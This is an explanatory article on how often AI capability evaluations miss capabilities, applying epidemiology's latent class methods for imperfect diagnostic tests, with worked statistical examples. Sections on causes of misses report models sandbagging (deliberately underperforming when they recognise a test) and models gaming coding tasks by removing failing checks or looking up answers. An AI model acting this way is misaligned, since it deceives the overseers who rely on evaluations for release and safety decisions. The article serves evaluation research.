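# Estimating how often AI capability evaluations miss a capability when there is no gold standard

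## What is a false negative in an AI capability evaluation, and why is there no answer key?

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a given thing, such as find a security flaw in software. The evaluator gives the model some tasks and scores its output. The result is a false negative when the model has the capability but the evaluation fails to show it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because nobody has a list of what each model can really do.

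*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The framework also distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on some occasion). Evaluators want to know about competence, but what they observe is performance.

Developers and governments use capability evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, that highly consequential release decisions rest partly on such tests. Negative results often serve as premises in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *What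 AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states the premise that if a model does not show a capability under evaluation, it probably cannot cause harm with it. In November 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for this kind of "inability" argument, with offensive cyber capabilities as the example. Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A false negative in those tests could have led to a release without the safeguards.

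### The vocabulary of test errors

Medicine's standard terms for describing imperfect diagnostic tests also apply to AI capability evaluations. An evaluation method corresponds to the test, and a case, such as one model paired with one task, corresponds to the patient. The method returns positive or negative for each case. Its sensitivity is the share of cases with the capability for which it returns positive, and its specificity is the share of cases without the capability for which it returns negative. The false-negative rate is one minus the sensitivity. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the capability.

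Suppose there are 1,000 cases, the prevalence is 0.3, and a method has sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.95. The results then look like this:

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 180 | 35 |
| Negative result | 120 | 665 |

The method misses 120 of the 300 cases that have the capability, so its false-negative rate is 0.4. But filling in the table requires knowing which column each case belongs in, and an evaluator of AI models has no gold standard, a reference that gives the true state of every case without error. The evaluator sees only the row totals, 215 positives and 785 negatives, and the 120 misses are somewhere among the negatives.

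### Why a failure says less than a success

Barnett and Thiergart argue that when a model completes a task, it has shown that it can do at least that much. When it fails, the fault may lie with the model or with the test. The success has to be genuine, though, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of false positives from models that look up the answers online or remove the failing checks from a programming task. This guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was written by government evaluators from ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. An evaluator can reread the record of a success and look for cheating, but the record of a failure may hold no trace of what the model could have done.

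*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives the asymmetry a formal basis. Suppose one program has a security flaw and another does not. A model that cannot tell them apart must treat both alike, and a tester who knows the difference will notice. But a model that can tell them apart can still answer as though it could not. Testing can therefore establish a lower bound on the distinctions a model can draw, but never an upper bound. The theorems concern telling inputs apart, which is necessary for success at a task but does not guarantee it. Still, anyone making a safety case who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model was cooperating.

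### Four ways to miss a capability

Uncooperative models are only one source of misses, and a good deal of the evidence concerns duller ones.

An evaluation can miss a capability because the evaluator stops too early. Models that work through a task in many steps consume tokens, the fragments of text that they read and write, and most evaluations cap the number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, in the institute's suite of narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Tasks that take a skilled person longer also need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these misses are concentrated among the hardest tasks. A larger budget does not always help, and on HealthBench,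 a test of health-related answers, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. But readers of a published score often cannot tell whether a larger budget would have raised it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the leaderboards of two prominent programming benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, specify no token limit. TerminalBench limits the time for each run instead, with a median limit of 15 minutes.

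The number of separate attempts matters in the same way. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of failing all of ten independent attempts. Whether such a model has the capability depends on how reliable a model must be to count as having it. A 10% success rate is little obstacle to an attacker who can retry many times, so an evaluator worried about that attacker should count the model as positive.

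Weak elicitation is another cause. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, further training or scaffolding (software that guides the model through a task step by step). AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Barnett and Thiergart recount an early example in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. Another team built better scaffolding, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The original 5% therefore reflected both weak elicitation and too few attempts.

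Elicitation can also fail for mundane reasons. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test-run transcripts in which reviewers found refusals and faults in tool use. A model that refuses to write an exploit, or whose command line does not work, gets the same score as a model that can't write one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, because of a bug or compression, and that aggregate scores can hide this. Based on such findings, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited those capabilities.

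A model may also underperform deliberately, or sandbag, doing worse under evaluation than it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed this in experiments, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Unlike the other causes of false negatives, sandbagging may persist even when the evaluator tries harder to elicit the capability. Mahran shows that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator who relies on behaviour alone can detect it.

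Finally, the model may succeed and the grader may miss it. The best-documented cases come from programming benchmarks, where automated tests decide whether a model's code is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, out of a set of 500, that one of the company's models had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

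The 59.4% may not hold for the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems that the model tended to fail. It amounts to some 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, and nobody audited the problems outside the sample. Not every flaw causes a false negative, either. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark to be broken, but some of these had tests so loose that incomplete work could pass. The best models were scoring 80.3% on that benchmark, so even a model that passed every sound task would have needed to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score.

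This last cause is an error of grading, and the other three are errors of elicitation. After a grading error, the transcript still contains the success, and a better grader can find it. Regrading is nearly useless against an elicitation error because the success never happened, though the transcript may contain clues such as a refusal or a broken tool. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators who use a language model as the judge check its verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. This check measures how well the judge grades transcripts, but not how well the transcripts represent the model's capabilities.

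### Why no reference settles the matter

Evaluators can build part of a gold standard by trying harder to elicit capabilities, since each genuine success adds a case whose true state is known. They can't confirm negatives this way, because better elicitation may always come later. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has elicited a capability optimally, and that new scaffolding or further training could turn a past failure into a success. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more compute stops extending the range of tasks a model can solve. That would be a real improvement, but a plateau under one kind of scaffolding does not rule out a rise under another. This uncertainty matters little for a small, old model and a very hard task, but it matters near the frontier, where the release decisions are.

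The other obstacle is that evaluators cannot test real misuse directly. Nobody should have someone try to make a biological weapon to find out whether a model can help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend using harmless proxy tasks instead, but concede that results on a proxy may not predict results on the real task. They suggest first checking that a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. A proxy could meet that threshold and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, so it would be far from a gold standard. They also hold that a false negative is worse than a false alarm in this setting, and they ask for studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it does not correct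 for poor elicitation or the wrong choice of proxy.

### What official assessments say about negative findings

Official bodies acknowledge these problems. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment because current methods do not reliably identify them. On red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find weaknesses, they write that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without effective elicitation an evaluation may significantly misestimate a model's capabilities, for instance by missing those it does not display under default settings. NIST, the US standards agency, observes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation are only beginning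 to emerge.

Bengio and colleagues also find that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so tests do not always make systems look safer than they are. The warnings about missed capabilities are also qualitative. They establish that misses happen, but they don't show a regulator whether evaluations miss one dangerous capability in fifty or one in three.

Row totals alone don't determine the false-negative rate either. In the example above, 215 of 1,000 cases came out positive because 300 had the capability and the method missed 40% of them. Suppose instead that 200 had the capability and the method, with the same specificity, found 175 of them. It would also raise 40 false alarms among the other 800 cases, so the total would still be 215, but the false-negative rate would be 12.5%. We could not distinguish these situations by testing more cases of the same sort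 with the same method. Applying a second method to the same cases adds a record of where the two methods agree and disagree. Epidemiologists have long used such patterns to estimate the error rates of diagnostic tests for diseases that no test identifies perfectly. The central question is whether agreement between imperfect methods can replace the missing reference for AI models too, and how much one must assume about the methods' errors before it does.

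## How can agreement between imperfect tests reveal their error rates?

Epidemiologists who compare imperfect tests usually begin with a two-class model. Every patient either has the disease or does not, but researchers see only the test results. Each test has its own fixed sensitivity and specificity. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the classes are hidden.

The model also needs a rule about how the tests' errors relate to each other. The usual rule is conditional independence, which means that once a patient's true state is known, one test's result gives no further information about another's. For example, three colleagues might travel to the same office from different homes, each deciding alone whether to bring an umbrella. A receptionist in a windowless lobby will notice that umbrellas tend to arrive together, because all three colleagues respond to the same rain.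 But when the receptionist knows it is raining, learning that one colleague forgot an umbrella doesn't help predict whether the others forgot theirs. Because rain accounts for all of the agreement, the receptionist can use the agreement to work out how often it rains and who is forgetful. This would go wrong if two of the colleagues relied on the same weather forecast, since they would then leave their umbrellas at home on the same rainy days.

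Under conditional independence, the probability of a whole pattern of results is a matter of multiplication. Write π for the prevalence, and Se and Sp for a test's sensitivity and specificity. The share of patients who test positive on all three of three tests is then

π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

The first term covers patients with the disease, and the second covers false alarms among everyone else. If a test is negative, 1 − Se replaces Se in the first term and Sp replaces 1 − Sp in the second. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for any number of tests.

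This example applies three methods of evaluating AI models to the same 10,000 cases, 30% of which have the capability. Method 1 is the one from the earlier example, with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.95. Method 2 has sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.90, and method 3 has 0.8 and 0.95. If their errors are conditionally independent, the expected results are as follows.

| Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Cases | Of these, with the capability |
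|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 1,010 | 1,008 |
| + | + | − | 285 | 252 |
| + | − | + | 448 | 432 |
| + | − | − | 407 | 108 |
| − | + | + | 705 | 672 |
| − | + | − | 800 | 168 |
| − | − | + | 587 | 288 |
| − | − | − | 5,758 | 72 |

The evaluator sees the column of cases but not the last column. The bottom row includes 72 cases in which all three methods missed the capability. The evaluator wants to infer the last column from the column of cases, and then calculate each method's false-negative rate.

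### Counting unknowns

Whether agreement can reveal error rates depends first on how many unknowns there are and how many frequencies the evaluator observes. With only methods 1 and 2, there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Two methods produce four patterns of results, but the four shares must add up to one, so only three can vary freely, which is too few to determine five unknowns. All three rows below lead to exactly the same results, in which both methods are positive for 12.95% of cases, only method 1 for 8.55%, only method 2 for 15.05% and neither for 63.45%.

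| Prevalence | Method 1: sensitivity | Method 1: specificity | Method 2: sensitivity | Method 2: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 0.20 | 0.775 | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.844 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.633 | 0.808 |

Method 1 misses 40% of the capabilities in the first row, 22.5% in the second and none in the third. Testing more cases would not show which row is correct, because all three fit even unlimited data equally well. In statistical terms, the false-negative rate is not identified.

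Researchers with two tests and one population therefore have to get at least two of the five unknowns from another source. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews many ways of doing so. A common one is to treat the established test as perfect, which fixes its sensitivity and specificity at one. Walter and Irwig warn that if the established test makes mistakes, the researcher will overestimate the new test's error rates. The researcher would count the established test's errors as errors of the new test, even if the new test were better.

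Another approach, proposed by Hui and Walter (1980) in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, is to give the same two tests to people from two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three free frequencies, so there are six in total, matching the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. If the disease is almost absent in one population and very common in the other, nearly all the positives in the first are false alarms, which reveals the tests' specificities, and many of the negatives in the second are misses. Hui and Walter showed that the method also works with less extreme prevalences, as long as they differ.

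The design rests on three assumptions:

1. The prevalence differs between the populations.
2. Each test has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in both populations.
3. The tests are conditionally independent.

The second assumption, that each test has the same error rates in both groups, is easy to overlook. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested. Walter and Irwig give the example of mammography, where the error rates may change with age because breast tissue does. A researcher who compared younger with older women because prevalence differs between them might therefore satisfy the first assumption but break the second. The two assumptions can also conflict more generally, since whatever makes a disease more common in one group may also make its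 cases more severe and easier to detect.

Researchers can check the second assumption if they have more populations than the estimate requires. In *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019) used two antibody tests on 1,473 cattle from 13 populations. They analysed their two study sites separately and found similar error rates at both. But even with all the data combined, the 95% interval for the commercial test's sensitivity ran from 0.655 to 0.991, so the check could have missed a fairly large difference between the sites.

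Hui and Walter tried their design on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two populations were 555 people from a school district in the southern US and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated the prevalence at 2.7% in the district and 71.7% at the sanatorium, and the false-negative rates at 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. The false-negative estimates could be checked here because the sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a bacterial culture had confirmed. Mantoux had missed 3.0% of these patients and Tine 3.3%, which is close to the estimates.

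This result is encouraging because the two tests are so alike. Hui and Walter thought conditional independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine both depend on a swelling in the skin of the arm 48 hours after the test. If they had missed many of the same patients, the estimated false-negative rates would probably have been well below the rates in the confirmed cases. However, the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study as the second population, so some patients are probably in both groups. The comparison also shows little about the second assumption, because by Hui and Walter's estimate only about 15 people in the school district had the disease. That is too few to tell whether the tests missed a larger share of them than of the sanatorium's patients.

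The count extends to any number of tests and populations. With R tests and S populations there are 2R + S unknowns, provided each test's error rates are the same everywhere, and S(2^R − 1) free frequencies. The frequencies are at least as numerous as the unknowns when

S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1)

With two tests, the researcher needs at least two populations to get enough frequencies, and with three tests, one population provides enough. A single test never does, however many populations the researcher adds, because each one adds both a frequency and an unknown.

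| Design | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 9 | 15 |

Three tests in one population thus provide just enough frequencies and do not need a second population with the same error rates. But they leave no extra frequencies to check the model. Four tests leave six extra, and Walter and Irwig explain that researchers can use these to test whether the results fit conditional independence, though such a test may have little power to detect a failure.

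*Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* argues for a "Rule of Three", under which three observations per person with the same test are enough to estimate its error rates. There are three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity), and the number of positives out of three supplies three free frequencies. But the repetitions have to err independently, and a test that misses a patient for some lasting reason will tend to miss the same patient again.

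### Why enough frequencies may still not be enough

A model can have at least as many frequencies as unknowns and still not be identified. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, describe the opposite view as a common belief that the statistician Leo Goodman refuted in 1974. Hui and Walter's design, for example, fails when the two populations have the same prevalence, because the second population repeats the frequencies of the first, leaving three frequencies and five unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the design can perform very poorly even when the prevalences are only similar.

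Goodman's example is less obvious because it has more free frequencies than unknowns. There are three hidden classes instead of two (say healthy, mildly ill and severely ill) and four tests that each return positive or negative, which gives 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies. But Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the frequencies such a model can produce fill a space of only 13 dimensions. The 14 unknowns can therefore vary together along a curve without changing the frequencies.

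Allman and colleagues build on a theorem by J. Kruskal that gives a condition under which the answer is unique. For two classes and three yes-or-no tests, the condition is that both classes contain some cases and every test returns positive more often in one class than in the other. The three-method example meets this condition. More classes require more tests, and Allman and colleagues show that for three classes, five yes-or-no tests are enough for all but a negligible set of exceptional values. A researcher with three tests can fit two classes but cannot learn from the data whether there are really three, as there might be if some cases of a disease are much harder to detect than others.

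### Solving for three tests

For three tests in one population, the error rates have an exact solution that can be worked out with a pocket calculator. Pepe and Janes derived it because they thought researchers were trusting a method without seeing how it worked (*Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, 2005; journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, 2007). Researchers usually let software find the estimates, but the exact solution shows which features of the data determine them.

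Start with the quantity J = Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's index. It is the gap between how often a test is positive for cases with the disease and how often it is positive for cases without. A perfect test has J = 1, and a test that ignores the disease entirely has J = 0. Let p be the test's positive rate in the whole population. Among cases with the disease the positive rate is higher than p by (1 − π)J, and among the others it is lower than p by πJ. Hence

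Se = p + (1 − π)J and 1 − Sp = p − πJ

The evaluator observes p, so it remains to find π and the three values of J.

The first clue is how often two tests agree on a positive. If tests i and j had nothing to do with each other, both would be positive for a share pᵢpⱼ of the cases. The covariance cᵢⱼ is the share for which both are actually positive, minus pᵢpⱼ. Under conditional independence, the tests go together only because both respond to the disease. In a share π of the cases, both positive rates are above average, by (1 − π)Jᵢ and (1 − π)Jⱼ. In the remaining share 1 − π, both are below average, by πJᵢ and πJⱼ. Multiplying the deviations and averaging over the two classes gives

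cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)² JᵢJⱼ + (1 − π)π² JᵢJⱼ = π(1 − π) JᵢJⱼ

Three tests have three such covariances. They cannot settle the prevalence by themselves, because π(1 − π) is the same for a prevalence of 0.3 as for one of 0.7, and because a smaller value of π(1 − π) could go with larger values of J. The missing clue comes from all three tests together. The third central moment, m, is the average product of the three tests' deviations from their positive rates. The evaluator calculates it from the observed shares as

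m = p₁₂₃ − p₁₂p₃ − p₁₃p₂ − p₂₃p₁ + 2p₁p₂p₃

where p₁₂ is the share of cases positive on tests 1 and 2, and p₁₂₃ is the share positive on all three. The same averaging over the two classes as before now gives

m = π(1 − π)³ J₁J₂J₃ − (1 − π)π³ J₁J₂J₃ = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) J₁J₂J₃

Dividing m by the square root of the product of the three covariances makes every J cancel (as long as they are positive):

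V = m / √(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

V depends on nothing but the prevalence. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives π(1 − π) = 1/(4 + V²), and therefore

π = ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²))

(The 2005 working paper prints a plus sign under the root where the derivation requires this minus.) With the prevalence in hand, the covariances yield each test's J. For test 1,

J₁ = √( c₁₂c₁₃ / (c₂₃ π(1 − π)) )

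and the same formula with the numbers exchanged works for the other two.

Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on how the three-way association compares with the two-way ones. An intuitive explanation is that V is the skewness of the hidden true state. When a disease is rare, the distribution of the true state is skewed, with many people slightly below the average and a few far above it. If the tests are any good, this skew appears in the results as a small group of people who are positive on every test. When half the people have the disease, the distribution is symmetric, so V is zero and the formula gives π = ½.

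The formula for J gives test 1 a high value if it agrees strongly with tests 2 and 3, relative to how strongly they agree with each other. The agreement between tests 2 and 3 is the baseline because it shows how well those two track the disease.

### The three-method example worked through

The evaluator starts with the column of visible cases. Adding up the rows in which each method is positive gives positive rates of 0.215, 0.28 and 0.275 for methods 1, 2 and 3. Methods 1 and 2 are both positive in a share of 0.1295, so their covariance is 0.1295 − 0.215 × 0.28 = 0.0693. The covariance is 0.0866 for methods 1 and 3 and 0.0945 for methods 2 and 3. The joint third central moment of the three methods is 0.0208.

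The product of the three covariances has a square root of 0.0238, so V is 0.873. Then π(1 − π) = 1/(4 + 0.762) = 0.21, and the smaller root is π = 0.3. For method 1, J² is 0.0693 × 0.0866 / (0.0945 × 0.21), or 0.3025, so J is 0.55. In the same way, J is 0.60 for method 2 and 0.75 for method 3. The sensitivities follow:

- Method 1: 0.215 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.6
- Method 2: 0.28 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.7
- Method 3: 0.275 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.8

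Subtracting 0.3 × J from each test's positive rate gives false-positive rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, which correspond to the original specificities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95. The evaluator has now recovered all seven unknowns without knowing the true state of any case.

But the formula for the prevalence has a second root, 0.7, which belongs to a solution with the two classes swapped. In this solution, 70% of the cases have the capability, the methods' sensitivities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, and their specificities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. These values produce exactly the same eight frequencies. All three methods are now worse than chance, with J equal to −0.55, −0.60 and −0.75, so a negative result is evidence that the capability is present.

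More data cannot rule out the mirror image, because the two solutions differ only in which class is labelled "has the capability". *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* treats the choice as a matter of prior belief: someone who thought all the tests were catastrophically poor would read positive results as evidence of health. Assuming that the tests are better than chance removes the problem. Assuming this of one test is enough when all the covariances are positive, because the three values of J must then have the same sign. Hui and Walter made the assumption about the established test, because a test worse than chance would have no practical value. This assumption is much weaker than conditional independence, and few people would dispute it for a sensible test.

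### Three radiologists and 1,692 chest X-rays

The solution applies to real data from Walter and Irwig. Three experienced readers independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The counts below show how many men's X-rays the given readers, and no others, judged to show thickening.

| None | Only 1 | Only 2 | Only 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All three |
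|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,513 | 23 | 59 | 21 | 12 | 19 | 11 | 34 |

Walter and Irwig assumed two classes and conditionally independent errors, and found the best-fitting values numerically. The exact solution gives the same answers. The covariances are 0.0236 for readers 1 and 2, 0.0287 for readers 1 and 3, and 0.0232 for readers 2 and 3, and the third central moment is 0.0156. These values give a V of 3.93 and a prevalence of 5.4%.

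| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| False-negative rate | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.251 |
| Standard error of the false-negative rate | 0.112 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| False-negative rate if the majority is always right | 0.145 | 0.250 | 0.158 |

The bottom row shows the results of taking the majority opinion as the truth. If only one reader noticed a man's thickening, he is classed as healthy, so the two misses are scored as correct and the reader who was right is given a false alarm. All three false-negative rates are much lower than in the latent class model.

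The model's estimates are still very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for reader 2's false-negative rate is 2% to 69%, because only about 92 of the 1,692 men had the condition by the model's estimate. The estimates also imply that all three readers missed about two of the 92. Those two men were not observed separately from the rest of the 1,513 whose X-rays all three readers passed as clear. Their number depends entirely on multiplying the three false-negative rates together, which is valid only if the readers' errors are independent.

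Walter and Irwig note that reader 2 may be less accurate than the other readers, or may have used different criteria for what counts as thickening. They add that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3, which would make those two seem more accurate than they are. Because there are seven unknowns and only seven frequencies, the data cannot show which explanation is correct.

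Even with three tests, the data sometimes contradict the model. If all three tests are better than chance and conditionally independent, every pair must have a positive covariance. In *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* (Nganga and Mweu, 2025), 37 of 376 patients in Nairobi tested positive on both the Widal test for typhoid and a rapid antigen test. Two unrelated tests with the same positive rates would have given about 41. The covariance is therefore slightly negative, though chance could easily account for a shortfall of this size. The exact solution would require the square root of a negative number, so the estimates can't be calculated from the frequencies by algebra alone. Software can still find the permissible values that fit best, as Nganga and Mweu's did.

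### What do the two classes stand for?

The mathematics sorts cases into two classes, but it does not establish that either class corresponds to the disease the researcher had in mind. A study of foot-and-mouth disease shows how much this can matter. Bronsvoort, Toft and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, compared three blood tests on 1,375 cattle from five administrative areas of Cameroon. All three tests are designed to detect antibodies that cattle produce in response to the live virus. They assumed that prevalence differed between the areas, that each test was equally accurate in every area, and that the tests' errors were conditionally independent. This left 11 unknowns to estimate from 35 free frequencies.

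| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| C-ELISA | 96.9% | 90.9% |
| I-ELISA | 97.1% | 88.8% |
| CHEKIT | 33.2% | 99.0% |

An earlier study by some of the same researchers treated the virus neutralisation test as a gold standard and estimated the C-ELISA's sensitivity in this cattle population at 71%. Bronsvoort and colleagues attribute the difference largely to what the tests detect. The neutralisation test finds antibodies that can persist for years after an infection, whereas the antibodies that the newer tests detect seem to last only 6 to 12 months. An animal that had recovered long ago therefore counted as a miss for the C-ELISA in the earlier study but as a correct negative in the latent class analysis. In effect, the earlier study measured how well the C-ELISA detected any past infection, while the latent class analysis measured how well it detected recent exposure, which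 is what people trying to control an outbreak want to know about.

An earlier study of reference blood samples had suggested that CHEKIT's sensitivity was 98%, about three times the estimate from the Cameroonian herds. Bronsvoort and colleagues point out that sensitivity depends on how long ago the animals were infected and on their history of exposure, so experimental samples may be a poor guide to sensitivity in the field.

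To check their results, they repeated the analysis with each pair of tests and found no discernible difference for the full sample, though the CHEKIT's sensitivity shifted somewhat when they used only young animals. Allowing any two of the tests to have related errors did not improve the fit. The estimated prevalences followed a pattern across the five areas similar to that of the outbreaks herdsmen had reported over the previous year. This last check is the most persuasive because the herdsmen's reports did not depend on the blood tests.

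The independence assumption is harder to accept. Lewis and Torgerson consider it reasonable only for tests based on different biology, and these three all detect antibodies to the same viral protein. Bronsvoort and colleagues reply that the hidden state should be understood as the presence of those antibodies, and that given this state there is no reason to expect the tests' errors to be related. This makes the assumption more plausible by narrowing what the tests are meant to detect. For example, an infected animal that has not yet produced antibodies now counts as negative, not as a case that all three tests missed.

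Bronsvoort and colleagues accept that in a latent class analysis the disease is essentially whatever the tests agree on. Likewise, if three AI evaluation methods all used short tasks, they could agree closely about which models can do short tasks, and the resulting false-negative rates would measure how often the methods miss that ability. A model that could carry out a long cyberattack but did poorly on short exercises would count as a true negative.

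## How are these models fitted, and how many cases do they need?

The pocket-calculator solution works for three tests that each give a yes-or-no result for every case. With more tests, more categories or missing results, researchers usually have software search for the values that make the observed results most probable (the maximum likelihood estimates). A popular search method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often clinicians record a patient's state incorrectly when the true state is unknown.

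Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the original data, in which five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart. The model gives each rater an error table, which lists how likely the rater is to choose each category for each true category. With two categories, the table contains only the rater's sensitivity and specificity, and Pullin and colleagues note that the model is then the same as Hui and Walter's. The model also assumes conditional independence.

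If we knew the true states, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable true states. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Take the majority vote as each case's provisional true state.
2. Calculate the prevalence and each rater's error table as if the provisional states were correct.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each possible true state for every case.
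4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation, or EM. For two classes, let wᵢ be the current probability that case i has the capability, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if method j is positive for that case and 0 if it is negative. With N cases, step 2 is

π = Σwᵢ / N

Seⱼ = Σwᵢxᵢⱼ / Σwᵢ and Spⱼ = Σ(1 − wᵢ)(1 − xᵢⱼ) / Σ(1 − wᵢ)

where the sums run over the cases. A case with a probability of 0.25 counts as a quarter of a capable case and three quarters of an incapable one. Step 3 is Bayes' theorem:

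wᵢ = πAᵢ / (πAᵢ + (1 − π)Bᵢ)

Aᵢ is the probability of case i's results if the case has the capability, and Bᵢ is the probability of the same results if it doesn't. Each is a product with one factor per method, as in the formula for three tests.

### One round by hand

Suppose three methods, X, Y and Z, give these results for six cases.

| Case | X | Y | Z | Majority vote | w after one round | w after two rounds |
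|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | + | + | − | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | − | + | + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | − | + | − | 0 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| E | − | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | − | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By majority vote, A, B and C have the capability, so the prevalence starts at 0.5. X and Z each detected two of these three, which gives them a sensitivity of 2/3, and Y detected all three, which gives it a sensitivity of 1. The only apparent false alarm is Y's positive on D, so Y has a specificity of 2/3 and the others have 1.

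If D has the capability, the probability of its results is 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/9. If it does not, the probability is 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The prevalence of one half cancels, so w for D is (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/3) = 0.25. The other cases keep the same w, because A, B and C each have a positive from X or Z, neither of which has had a false positive so far, and E and F each have a negative from Y, which has had no false negatives.

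In the second round there are 3.25 capable cases. The sensitivity of X and Z falls to 2/3.25, or 0.62, so their negatives on D count for less, and w for D rises to 0.39. It keeps rising towards 1, so the algorithm eventually counts D as capable despite the two-to-one majority against it. If A, B, C and D all have the capability, X and Z produce each possible combination of results exactly once among the four, as expected if the two methods are independent and each miss half the time. The majority vote gave each a false-negative rate of one third because it left out D, which they both missed.

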